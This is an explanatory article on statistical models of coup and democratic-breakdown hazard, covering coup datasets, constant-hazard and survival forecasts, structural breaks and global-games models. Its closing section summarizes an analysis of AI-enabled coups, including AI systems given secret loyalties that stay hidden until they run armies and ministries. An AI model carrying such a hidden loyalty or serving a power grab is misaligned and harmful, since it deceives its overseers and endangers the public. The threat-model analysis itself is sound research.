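# Structural-break and regime-switching models of coup and democratic-breakdown risk during the transition to transformative AI

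## Political hazards and what it means for them to change

Structural-break and regime-switching models are statistical models in which the rate of an event can change over time. Economists use them to study growth, inflation and interest rates, and political scientists have applied them to the use of force and the survival of democracies. Here the events are coups and democratic breakdowns, and the suspected cause of change is transformative AI, meaning AI able to replace most human labour, including the work of soldiers and officials.

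Forecasters of political upheaval usually work out how often coups have struck countries of a certain kind and assume that rate will continue. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) makes a forecast of this sort for the world's democracies and grants that it can hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist. Transformative AI might change them, since a ruler who could run an army and a bureaucracy without people would depend less on people's cooperation. If AI changes the process that produces coups and breakdowns, past rates will be misleading. But there is little data for modeling such a change, because nobody has yet observed one.

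### Coups, takeovers and breakdowns

A coup attempt, as Powell and Thyne define it in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. Nearly every word of that rules something out. "Illegal" rules out ordinary pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister to resign in 2008. "Overt" rules out plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent as a pretext for repression. And because the plotters must come from inside the state, rebellions, mass protests and invasions fall outside the definition. The Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 was therefore no coup, while the overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 was one, since Iranians carried it out, whatever help they had from the CIA. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven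 days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 kept Gorbachev out for three, so theirs failed. (Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week line is somewhat arbitrary.)

Powell and Thyne built their dataset by merging 14 earlier lists, checking the entries against press archives and removing about 800 alleged coups. That left 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have declined since, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Thin Western press coverage may have hidden some early or remote attempts, though checks by region and decade found no significant bias. Powell and Thyne still maintain the list. They tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they expect to make substantial revisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular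 Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490.

Other definitions give other totals, so any quoted coup rate has to identify its dataset. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,000 coup events between 1945 and 2023: 443 realized coups, 352 attempts and 205 conspiracies, a category that Powell and Thyne deliberately exclude. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses the Cline Center's data and finds coup activity in roughly 8% of countries in an average year.

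Powell and Thyne also leave out "self-coups", in which the sitting leader seizes extra power, although this is one of the two main ways democracies break down. Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, distinguishes military coups, in which the armed or security forces remove an elected government (Chile in 1973), from incumbent takeovers, in which an elected leader dismantles democracy from within office, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. His examples of takeovers include Hitler's chancellorship and the rule of Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez. Of the 90 democratic breakdowns he counts between 1789 and 2008, 55 were coups, 27 were takeovers, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings. "Democratic breakdown" covers all of these, but not the many coups that topple dictators. For example, the Mauritanian officers who removed President Taya in 2005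 went on to hold elections.

Incumbent takeovers are harder to date than coups. A leader can gather power for years without ending democracy, and *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* treats a takeover as only one of three possible outcomes of this process. The date of a takeover, and sometimes whether one happened at all, therefore depends on the rater's threshold for breakdown. In Treisman's tabulation, coups account for 44% of breakdowns and incumbents for 49% under the Polity ratings, which reach back to the 1800s. Under the Freedom House ratings, which start in 1972 and have a stricter threshold, the shares are 23% and 76%. Some breakdowns involve both, as in Panama in 1951, when the president dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution and the military then ousted him. Treisman attributes that breakdown to the president because he acted first.

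### From a rate to a probability

The hazard is the rate at which an event such as a coup occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. This condition excludes cases that are no longer at risk, such as a democracy that broke down last year. Coup attempts can recur, so time at risk is counted from zero again after each one.

If the hazard is a constant λ per year, the probability of at least one event within T years is

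P = 1 − exp(−λT)

We can derive this by dividing the T years into n short, equal slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of no event in any of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices shrink. The chance of at least one event is therefore P = 1 − exp(−λT).

An illustrative hazard of 0.03 per year is close to the annual risk of 1 in 33 that Svolik estimates for coups against new democracies. At that hazard, the formula gives a risk of 26% over ten years. Multiplying 3% by ten gives 30%, which is tolerably close. Over forty years, however, multiplication gives an impossible 120%, while the formula gives 70%.

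When the hazard changes during the period, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces λT. If the hazard in the same illustrative case doubles to 0.06 halfway through the decade, the sum is 0.45 and the probability is 36%, but a forecaster who missed the doubling would still estimate 26%.

### Four things that look alike in a graph

The data-generating process is the real mechanism, with its parameters, that produces the observed events. For coups it includes the grievances of officers, their guess at who would join them, and whatever the ruler has done to keep the army divided. Some of this makes a country vulnerable and some of it only settles the date: *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) builds its forecasts on that distinction between structural conditions and triggers. Nobody observes the process itself. Researchers have a list of dates, some facts about each country, and a simplified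 equation that stands in for the mechanism, for instance

log λ = α + βx

Here x is a predictor, such as national income, α sets the general level of the hazard, and β sets how strongly the predictor raises or lowers it. If the number of coups per year rises or falls and stays at the new level for a while, at least four different things could have happened.

Random events can cluster by chance. Powell and Thyne's 457 coup attempts over 61 years average about 7.5 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts were independent and this rate never changed. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of such events, implies that about five of the 61 years would still have had 12 or more attempts, and three or four would have had three or fewer. A historian could easily mistake these years for distinct episodes that need separate explanations. Real coups probably cluster more than this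 because one coup tends to lead to another, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. But the strength of that contagion can stay constant for decades, so even a cluster too large to be explained by chance need not mean that any parameter has changed.

A hazard can change because a predictor changes. If a country grows richer and its hazard falls, x has changed but α and β have not, so the old equation correctly predicts the lower hazard. Wealth seems to protect democracies. Treisman finds that economic development and a long democratic history are both robustly associated with survival, and *Debate* (2022), an article in the Journal of Democracy, reaches a similar conclusion about development from data for 1920–2019. Age can work the same way. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014) finds that democracies at some point become durably safer from coups, though not from takeovers. As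 the world's democracies age, fewer of them would therefore fall to coups, even if each new democracy faced exactly the risks its predecessors did.

A statistical test can indicate that a predictor's effect has changed when only the predictor itself has. Hansen (2012) gives an example from American GDP in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting. A standard test for a break in the forecasting equation gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a test statistic this large would occur less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed. When he used a method that allows for changes in the predictors and works better in small samples, the p-value rose to 0.106 and the break was no longer statistically significant.

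**Gradual drift** occurs when α or β changes a little each year, as it might if officers slowly came to regard coups as disreputable. Nishi (2024), in *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression*, sets out the usual mathematical forms: a smooth curve, a random walk (in which each period adds a small random step to the last value), an abrupt break, and mixtures of these. His estimator absorbs a small jump into the smooth path without harm, but a larger jump biases the result. Most research has addressed abrupt change. Methods for detecting gradual change are much scarcer, according to *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes* (2014). This matters here because armies and ministries would probably adopt AI over years, and an analyst who has only break models will represent a gradual change as a series of sudden jumps.

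A **structural break** is a lasting change in the parameters of the data-generating process. The date at which it occurs is the change point, which econometricians tend to call the "break-point". Usually the researcher has to estimate this date. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, use "structural stability" for the opposite assumption, that one relationship holds over the whole sample, and warn that ignoring real parameter changes produces flawed forecasts. They trace part of economists' worry to the Lucas critique of 1976. Robert Lucas argued that people adjust their decisions when policy changes, so parameters estimated under one policy may not hold under the next. The argument extends fairly easily to coups. The α and β of a coup model summarize choices made by officers and rulers, and a technology that gave them new options could alter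 those choices.

A structural break is a lasting change, so one terrible year does not count as one. In the first years after a real break, the graph may look no different from a run of bad luck.

### Which parameter changed

A break can change the level of the hazard (α) or the effect of a predictor (β), with very different consequences. In an illustrative world where each doubling of income halves the hazard of a coup, a country four times as rich as another faces a quarter of the hazard, all else equal.

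| Illustrative annual hazard | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Before any break | 4% | 1% |
| After a break in the level that doubles every hazard | 8% | 2% |
| After a break in the effect of income that removes its protection | 4% | 4% |

In a world split equally between these two kinds of country, a break in the level would raise the average hazard from 2.5% to 5%, and a break in the effect of income would raise it to 4%. A graph of total coups would step upward either way. But after a break in the level, the richer country's hazard would still be a quarter of the poorer one's. A break in the effect of income would quadruple the richer country's hazard and leave the poorer country's unchanged.

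Treisman uses income and political history to forecast an extremely low hazard of democratic breakdown for the United States. Even if that hazard doubled, it would still be extremely low. But if wealth and long experience of democracy stopped protecting countries, his estimate would be almost useless for the United States. The idea that AI could make human cooperation dispensable suggests this second kind of change.

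Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, call a structural change model "pure" if every coefficient may shift and "partial" if some stay fixed. A partial model can give more precise estimates and more powerful tests, provided that the fixed coefficients really are constant. *Selective linear segmentation for detecting relevant parameter changes* (2024) explains that letting every parameter change makes it hard to tell which one did. It also makes forecasts worse, because the model estimates an unchanged parameter twice from two short stretches of data instead of once from a long one. Coups are so rare that few coup models have enough data to split this way.

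The word "regime" causes confusion in this literature because it has three meanings. To political scientists, a regime is a system of rule, such as a democracy or a military dictatorship, and regime change is its replacement. Casini and Perron use "regime" for the period between two breaks, so a series with m breaks has m + 1 regimes. In "regime-switching" models, the best known of which is the Markov-switching model, a regime is an unobserved condition of the process, with its own hazard, which the process can leave and later re-enter. A country may pass through several of these conditions under one constitution, or replace a junta with a parliament while α and β stay the same. From here on, "regime" has its political meaning, except in the name "regime-switching", and the unobserved condition is called a "hidden state".

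## Forecasting with a constant historical hazard

Most forecasts of coups and democratic breakdowns do not allow for a structural break. They use a constant-hazard model, which assumes either that the historical rate of an event will continue or that α and β will stay fixed, in which case a country's hazard changes only when its predictors change.

### A pooled rate

The simplest method estimates the hazard as k/T, where k is the number of events and T is the number of country-years (one country observed for one year). In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) count 293 coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data between 1970 and 2019, or 2.6% of country-years. Applying 2.6% to every country ignores how much countries differ, but using only each country's own record would give a hazard of zero to any country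 that has never had a coup.

The usual compromise is a gamma prior. The forecaster starts out uncertain about the hazard λ and describes that uncertainty with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)·exp(−bλ). Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of k events in T years is proportional to λ^k·exp(−λT). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+k−1)·exp(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is

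posterior mean hazard = (a + k) / (b + T)

So the prior has the same effect as b extra years of data with a events in them. The probability of at least one event in the next t years, allowing for the remaining uncertainty about λ, is

P = 1 − [(b + T) / (b + T + t)]^(a+k)

With a = 0.5 and b = 20, for example, the prior mean is 2.5% a year. A country with three coups in 60 years has an estimated hazard of 3.5/80, or 4.4% a year, and a 34% risk of at least one coup in the next decade. A country with no coups in 60 years has an estimated hazard of 0.5/80, or 0.6% a year, and a ten-year risk of 6%.

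When a country has had no coups, the numerator of its estimated hazard comes entirely from the prior. A forecaster with the same prior mean but twice the confidence in it (a = 1, b = 40) would estimate 1% from the same record instead of 0.6%. It takes many years of data to settle the disagreement, because even at a hazard of 5% a year, a country has a 1 in 20 chance of going 60 years without a coup.

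The formula also reacts very slowly to a break. Suppose the hazard of the country with the clean record suddenly jumps to 10% a year. The next decade will bring one coup on average, and if it brings exactly one, the estimate will then be 1.5/90, or 1.7%. The estimate stays low because the model assumes a constant hazard, so the 60 quiet years before the jump still count as evidence about the hazard after it.

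### Which years to count

One remedy is to drop the older years, but the estimate then depends on the starting year. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), a crowd-forecasting platform, used Powell and Thyne's data as compiled by Voice of America and found an average of 1.65 successful coups a year for 1960–2023. For the years since 2000, the same forecaster found about 1.0. The later start lowers the chance of at least one successful coup in a year from 81% to about 65%.

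These figures must be for Africa alone. A rate of 1.65 a year over 64 years gives about 106 coups, whereas Powell and Thyne's worldwide list has 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024, according to the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. The worldwide rates below come from adding and subtracting published totals, so they are approximate.

| Powell and Thyne's data | Long window | Short window |
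|---|---|---|
| Successful coups, Africa | 1.65 a year (1960–2023) | 1.0 a year (2000–2023) |
| Successful coups, world | 3.3 a year (1950–2024) | 1.3 a year (2011–2024) |
| All attempts, world | 6.7 a year (1960–2023) | 3.2 a year (2000–2023) |

In every row, the short window cuts the rate by more than a third. The choice of dataset matters about as much. The latest version of the Cline Center's list has 472 realized coups between 1945 and early 2026, or nearly six a year. The forecaster on the RAND platform also made an arithmetic error, halving the annual probability of 81% to get a six-month probability of 40%. The correct method is to halve the expected number of coups, to 0.825, which gives a probability of 56%. The error lowered the forecast about as much as dropping the years before 2000 would have.

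The coups of 2020–23 allow a small test of the two kinds of window. Cebotari and colleagues report an average of 12 attempts a year in the 1960s and three a year in 2010–19, then 15 between 2020 and early September 2023. A forecaster who had used 2010–19 would have expected about 11 in that time. One who had used everything since 1960 would have expected about 25. The short window did much better, and it also makes the "surge" in coups look less dramatic. At a steady three a year, 15 or more attempts would occur in such a period about 15% of the time by chance. (Fourteen of the 15 were in sub-Saharan Africa, though, so something may well have changed there.)

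Short windows give noisy estimates. Suppose a region's coup rate dropped ten years ago and is now exactly one a year. The last ten years all reflect the current rate but contain only about ten coups. The last 40 years contain many more, but three-quarters of those years came before the drop. The typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate is as follows.

| Illustrative break ten years ago | Error using last 10 years | Error using last 40 years |
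|---|---|---|
| Rate fell from 2.0 to 1.0 a year | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Rate fell from 1.3 to 1.0 a year | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Including the old data makes the forecast much worse after the large break but slightly better after the small one, where the extra precision outweighs the bias. Forecasters usually don't know the size or date of the break, so they can't tell which row applies. They try to address this with statistical tests for breaks or by averaging over several windows.

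### Treisman's estimate for the United States

A survival model makes better use of old data, provided that the effects of its predictors really are constant. Treisman uses one with a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard of a democracy that has lasted t years is

h(t) = p·t^(p−1)·exp(α + βx)

If p is below 1, the hazard falls as the democracy ages, but along the same curve in every century. The common alternative is a logit model, which gives each country-year a probability P of breakdown such that log[P/(1 − P)] = α + βx. For rare events, odds nearly equal probabilities, so the two kinds of model behave similarly.

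Treisman fitted the model separately to four ratings of democracy: Polity, Freedom House, the expert surveys of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), and the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which records whether a country meets certain electoral thresholds. In the Polity version, which covers 3,656 country-years, the hazard is about 35% lower for each doubling of income per person and 8% lower for each extra percentage point of economic growth. Each earlier breakdown multiplies the hazard by more than four, but this effect nearly disappears under Freedom House and the Lexical Index.

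Entering recent values for the United States gives an annual hazard of breakdown of 0.0004 under Polity, or 1 in 2,500. The figure is 0.0007 for V-Dem's category of democracy, 0.006 for Freedom House's "free" status and 0.0000002 for the Lexical Index, or 1 in 5 million. The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest, so it would be a mistake to quote any one of them as the risk to American democracy. Treisman calls them ball-park figures and puts more weight on comparisons. Using Polity, he finds that Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to stop being a democracy than the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. No democracy has failed with an estimated hazard as low as the American one; the lowest was 0.0021, for Greece in 1949.

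The comparisons also vary. When Treisman dropped the predictors that were not statistically significant, the German multiple fell from 115 to 62. In an earlier summary for Good Authority, a political science site, it was 78. All three figures put the United States very far from Weimar, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the model.

The low hazard estimated for the United States depends on extrapolation. Leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy in Treisman's data has failed at an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 per person in 2018 and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy, both well outside that range. Treisman also extrapolates when he calculates that the economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the American hazard to Chile's level in 1972. The calculation compounds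 the 8% effect of each percentage point of growth about 60 times, and nobody knows whether that effect would hold in so deep a contraction.

In the published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) still finds the probability of American breakdown extremely low and repeats that patterns could change. He calls the fear of a global slide into autocracy premature, which is a little milder than the draft, where he called the alarm exaggerated.

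According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, according to V-Dem's notes on the data. The drop was about three times the next largest in any country, and the United States now ranks 51st of 179.

This doesn't directly contradict the estimate of 0.0007, which was the hazard of ceasing to be a democracy at all. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. But Treisman also fitted his model to V-Dem's threshold for *liberal* democracy, which the country has now fallen below, and again found that the recent American hazard was extremely low. So an event that was very improbable under the model has happened,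 at least in the judgment of V-Dem's experts.

One such event is weak evidence of a structural break, because the estimate may have been poor from the start. In the liberal-democracy version, neither income nor the length of democratic experience had a statistically significant effect, so it was never well established that they protected the United States at this threshold. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), a Journal of Democracy essay critical of the field, similarly argues that older, historically grounded theories of democratic stability would have pointed to the risk of backsliding, particularly in the United States. If that is right, forecasters need better predictors, and α and β may not have changed.

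Treisman told Gultasli in an interview, *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, that nobody yet knows whether the country is going through an intense challenge that democracy will survive or a long erosion.

### How well fixed models have lasted

Fitting a model to data up to some date and checking its later predictions worldwide is a fairer test than looking at one country. Treisman fitted a stripped-down model, with only income and state administrative capacity, to data up to 1999. He then fed in each democracy's later income and capacity and added up the predicted hazards for 2000–2018. The model predicted 22 breakdowns under Polity, where there were 22, 24 under Freedom House, where there were 22, and 30 under the Lexical Index, where there were 31. For V-Dem's democracies it predicted 19, but there were 40. Adding growth and several measures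 of democratic fragility raised that prediction to 46, but Treisman reports this fix only after the miss, so it counts for less than the three successes. The test is quite good evidence that the effects of income and state capacity carried over into 2000–2018.

The longest-running dispute about constancy concerns a model built for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", most of which were large shifts from democracy towards autocracy. Using the case-control method from medicine, they matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three stable countries from the same region and year, then looked for what had distinguished the unstable country from the stable ones two years earlier. The model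 needed only four predictors: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. It correctly classified over 80% of both the outbreaks and the stable cases.

The most dangerous condition by far was partial democracy with factionalism, where elections are competitive but flawed and polarized blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. The odds of instability in such countries were about 37 times those in full autocracies. For adverse regime changes alone, the odds ratio was 157, but the confidence interval ran from 21 to 1,164 because there were so few cases.

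Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model as a real forecaster would have used it. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated it from earlier data only and ranked the world's stable countries by risk. Of the 21 outbreaks that followed, 18 occurred in the top fifth of the ranking. That fifth also contained 233 country-years without an outbreak, so about 7% of its country-years had one, compared with 0.3% for countries ranked lower.

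Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, re-ran the model over other periods. Its accuracy varied substantially. It was highest in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. Two other models had similar problems, one of armed conflict and one of nonviolent uprisings that Chenoweth had co-written. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

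The IMF model seems to support the opposite conclusion. Cebotari and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict coups a year ahead using data on 55 predictors for 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. They then tested it on 2020–22. Ten countries had coups in that period, and all except Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest predicted risk. The AUC was 0.878, which means that a randomly chosen country-year with a coup had an 88% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen one without.

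That result slightly overstates how well the ranking predicted coups. The ranking averages predictions for three years, and those for 2021 and 2022 use data from 2020 and 2021. A coup in Mali in 2020 would therefore have raised Mali's position in the ranking used to predict it. The coups were also heavily concentrated in one region, so the nine successes are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

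Even so, the IMF result and the re-test can both be right, because a model can identify which countries are coup-prone and still be poor at predicting how many coups there will be. An AUC depends only on how a model ranks countries. If every country's hazard tripled, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the number of coups would triple. Cebotari and colleagues say that their model picks up lasting differences between countries more than the timing of shocks. Its strongest predictors are a small share of elderly people, a recent coup and low income, all of which change slowly.

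The two models also predict different events. The IMF model counts coups that replace one dictator with another, while Goldstone and colleagues usually excluded them but also predicted civil wars. The Task Force model relied heavily on one category of political regime, so it was more vulnerable if instability began to arise in other regimes. Its re-test also covered years well after its publication, whereas the IMF model has so far been tested only on three years that its developers chose, a stage at which the Task Force model also looked excellent.

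The IMF paper also contains some evidence of change. Political instability ranks higher when the model is refitted to 2000–2019 alone than it does in the full sample, which could reflect a real change in effects or just the smaller number of coups. The paper reports that economic instability and weak policies contributed most to coup risk from the 1970s to the 1990s, and political instability more recently. This is weaker evidence, because those contributions come from one model fitted to the whole period, so they change when the predictors' values change, even if every effect stays the same.

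### The case for assuming constancy

The best argument for a constant-hazard model is that coups and breakdowns are too rare to support a more complicated one. Goldstone and colleagues tried neural networks and many extra variables, but neither did substantially better than their four-predictor model. Treisman compared his model with a machine-learning system that drew on about 450 variables. For 2019–20, his top-20 lists contained four of the seven electoral democracies that failed and all four of the liberal democracies that lost that status. The machine-learning system identified three in each group. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to think that more complex models forecast better.

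Fixed parameters also make a model easy to refute. The Task Force model made definite, checkable predictions, so Bowlsby and colleagues could show that its performance had decayed. Someone who claims that the old patterns no longer apply can explain almost any outcome afterwards, unless they say in advance which parameter has changed and by how much.

Claims that the hazard has changed have often held up poorly. In the 2010s some scholars warned that falling public support for democracy, especially among the young, was a new threat to the West. Treisman re-ran the broadest study of the question and found that support had no measurable effect on the quality of liberal democracies, where it had been rising anyway. Comparisons with the 1930s are also unreliable. *Why Democracies Survive* points out that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are notorious because they were so exceptional. The American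 downgrade shows that alarmists can be right about a particular country, but a forecaster who had announced a break at every alarm since 1990 would have a poor record.

The hazard of democratic breakdown has stayed constant even through some large shocks. Treisman included an indicator for the years after 1989 in his models, and it was never statistically significant in the main versions. The end of the Cold War transformed world politics, but he detected no shift in the hazard beyond what the other predictors explained.

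Transformative AI is a harder case for this argument because it could let rulers do without soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey. Every ruler in these datasets, from the early 1800s on, needed such people. A regression cannot estimate the effect of a condition that never varies, so the effect of this one is included in α and in the estimated effects of income and experience. Past accuracy cannot show what those values would be if rulers no longer needed people who could refuse.

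## How a new technology could change the process

Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. Their forecasting models contained a fairly dependable relation between inflation and unemployment, and many concluded from it that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the models could not support this conclusion, however well they forecast. His reason, known as the Lucas critique, was that people who expect a different policy make different decisions, which changes the models' parameters.

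His discussion of consumer spending shows how this can happen. Suppose people spend a fixed fraction k of their permanent income, roughly what they expect to earn in the long run, and ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who relates their spending to their current income will find

estimated effect of income = k × V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of permanent income and V₂ the variance of temporary income. With illustrative values of k = 0.9 and equal variances, the estimated effect is 0.45. If a new policy removes three-quarters of the temporary variance, the effect rises to 0.72. The consumers still spend 90% of their permanent income, as they always did, but a forecast that used 0.45 would be badly wrong.

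The β on national income in a coup model could change in the same way, and Lucas would not have found a good forecasting record reassuring. Forecasters in his day kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors. This works well in the short run even if the parameters are drifting, but it doesn't show where they will drift next. Treisman's test on 2000–2018 is harder to dismiss because he did not adjust his parameters along the way, but it also covers only a period when rulers needed people.

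We can't use the Lucas critique to predict the size, direction or date of the change. Lucas was writing mainly about policy, and he mentions technology only in a footnote, as another source of drift. Predicting the change requires a model of the decisions that soldiers and plotters make.

### A coup as a coordination problem

Singh's *Seizing Power* argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. An officer who hears gunfire in the capital may dislike the president, but he cares much more about ending up on the winning side. The book draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It rejects both the idea that the better-armed side wins, as in a battle, and the idea that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

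In a hypothetical army with 100 officers, a coup will succeed if at least 50 of them join. If each officer expects the others to stay in barracks, nobody joins and the coup fails. If each expects the others to join, everyone does and it succeeds. The weapons and grievances are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the officers expect one another to do.

This explains why plotters so often head for the radio station. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes the argument that plotters need to convince the rest of the military that nearly everyone supports them and that any resistance is minor. Singh calls this bluff "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. The argument also helps explain why coups rarely involve much bloodshed, and why senior officers, whose claims of wide support are easier to believe, succeed more often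 than junior ones.

Beth Rabinowitz raises some good objections to explaining coup outcomes by coordination alone in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. The Turkish plotters of 2016 took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters confused the high command, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. A government's popularity may also matter, because it may make it harder for plotters to send a convincing message. Coordination is therefore probably only one of the things that determine whether a coup succeeds. It is the one that AI threatens most directly, though, because a machine that obeys one commander doesn't base its actions on what others might do.

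### Estimating the desire for a coup separately from its feasibility

Most coup models relate the number of coups directly to predictors such as income. A negative coefficient on income could mean that people in rich countries have less to gain from a coup or that rich states are harder to overthrow. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, from July 2026, tries to separate these explanations. A global game is a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private impression of the facts. This small uncertainty usually leaves only one stable outcome where there would otherwise be several, which gives researchers a definite prediction to compare with data.

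The model begins with the desire for a coup. Let b be the benefit of taking part in a successful coup, with the cost of taking part in a failed one set to 1. An attempt occurs whenever b is positive. Since b is a weighted sum of predictors, Xβ, plus a random term with a standard normal distribution,

P(attempt) = Φ(Xβ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Next, each potential participant decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. A regime with θ below 0 will fall whatever anyone does, and one with θ above 1 will survive even if everybody joins. Strength varies around a mean z, with a standard deviation of 1, and each participant sees it with an error of standard deviation σ. Someone who believes the coup will succeed with probability P expects to gain Pb − (1 − P) by joining, so he joins if P is at least 1/(1 + b).

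When σ is very small, the result is simple. Consider an officer who is exactly on the fence. He knows θ almost perfectly, but he has no idea whether his impression is more or less favourable than his colleagues'. As far as he can tell, any share of joiners from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the chance that the share reaches θ is 1 − θ. Setting this equal to 1/(1 + b) gives the strength of the strongest regime that a coup can topple:

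θ* = b / (1 + b)

If b is 1, for example, θ* is 0.5. A regime with a strength of 0.7 would then survive because the officers cannot count on one another, even though it would fall if everyone joined.

The Cline Center data cover 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021, of which 463 had a failed coup and 376 a successful one. Missing values for the main predictors reduce the sample to 5,076 country-years. Desire for coups is lower in countries that are richer, faster-growing, more democratic or longer under the same political system. The coefficient on income implies that doubling a country's income would lower an 8% annual risk of a coup attempt to about 6.3%. Income has no detectable effect on the strength of the regime, but this evidence is weaker because only the 398 country-years with coups provide information about strength.

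Attempts also become less likely each year for reasons the predictors do not capture. At the estimated rate, an 8% annual risk would fall to about 2.5% over 40 years in a country where nothing else changed. In terms of the constant-hazard model, α has been drifting downwards.

The estimates of σ are less reliable because they depend on coups with unexpected outcomes. The dataset has 11 that failed despite wide support and none that succeeded with very little. All 198 attempts classified as having little support failed, but most of them are probably the conspiracies on the Cline Center's list, and a plot that the police discover beforehand cannot succeed.

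The model is useful here because a researcher can change one part and leave the others alone. Making every country more democratic by one standard deviation lowers the desire for coups and cuts their number by 7%. Changing the strength of regimes alters only how many attempts succeed. The paper does this by adding one standard deviation of "coup-proofing", meaning arrangements such as rival security forces that are supposed to stop coups. Successful coups rise by 15% instead of falling. Rulers in danger are the ones who adopt such arrangements, so the coefficient probably reflects that danger rather than the arrangements' effect. Better information hardly changes the success rate, though it reduces the number of widely supported coups that fail.

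The model assumes that attempts depend only on b, so a regime's strength doesn't affect how many occur. This is hard to believe of people who risk execution if they fail. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) assumes instead that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, they act once their chance of success reaches one-half. Regime strength then changes the number of attempts, while the success rate stays near one-half. This pattern matches the record since the 1960s quite well.

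The disagreement affects where a break would appear. If AI made governments easier to overthrow, the global-games model would predict a higher success rate from the same number of attempts, while Capozza's would predict more attempts with about the same success rate. A forecaster who tracked only the number of attempts or only the success rate could miss the change.

### What AI could do for a plotter

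In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems better than the top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden until the systems were running armies and ministries. A few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

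The argument comes without estimates of the risk. Applied to the quantities that a forecaster would need, it implies roughly this:

| Quantity | AI workforce loyal to one leader | AI with a secret loyalty | Exclusive access to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of potential plotters | Little change: mostly heads of state and commanders | Rises: adds AI executives, engineers and foreign agents | Rises: adds AI executives and some officials |
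| Attempt rate | Rises, as leaders need fewer allies | Rises if plotters expect to go undetected | Rises as weapons and planning improve |
| Chance of success | Rises, as nobody refuses orders | Rises through surprise | Rises, especially if rivals are far behind |
| Warning time | Possibly years, as deployment is visible | Almost none | Short |
| Duration of rule afterwards | Much longer | Longer, if later systems inherit the loyalty | Longer while the advantage lasts |

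The loyal workforce is the most clearly connected to the coordination problem. Today a head of state who wants to close parliament must find soldiers willing to do it, and each soldier will wonder whether the others will obey. If one person commanded machines that could do the soldiers' work, the global-games model would lose its second stage, which is a bigger change than a new value for one of its parameters.

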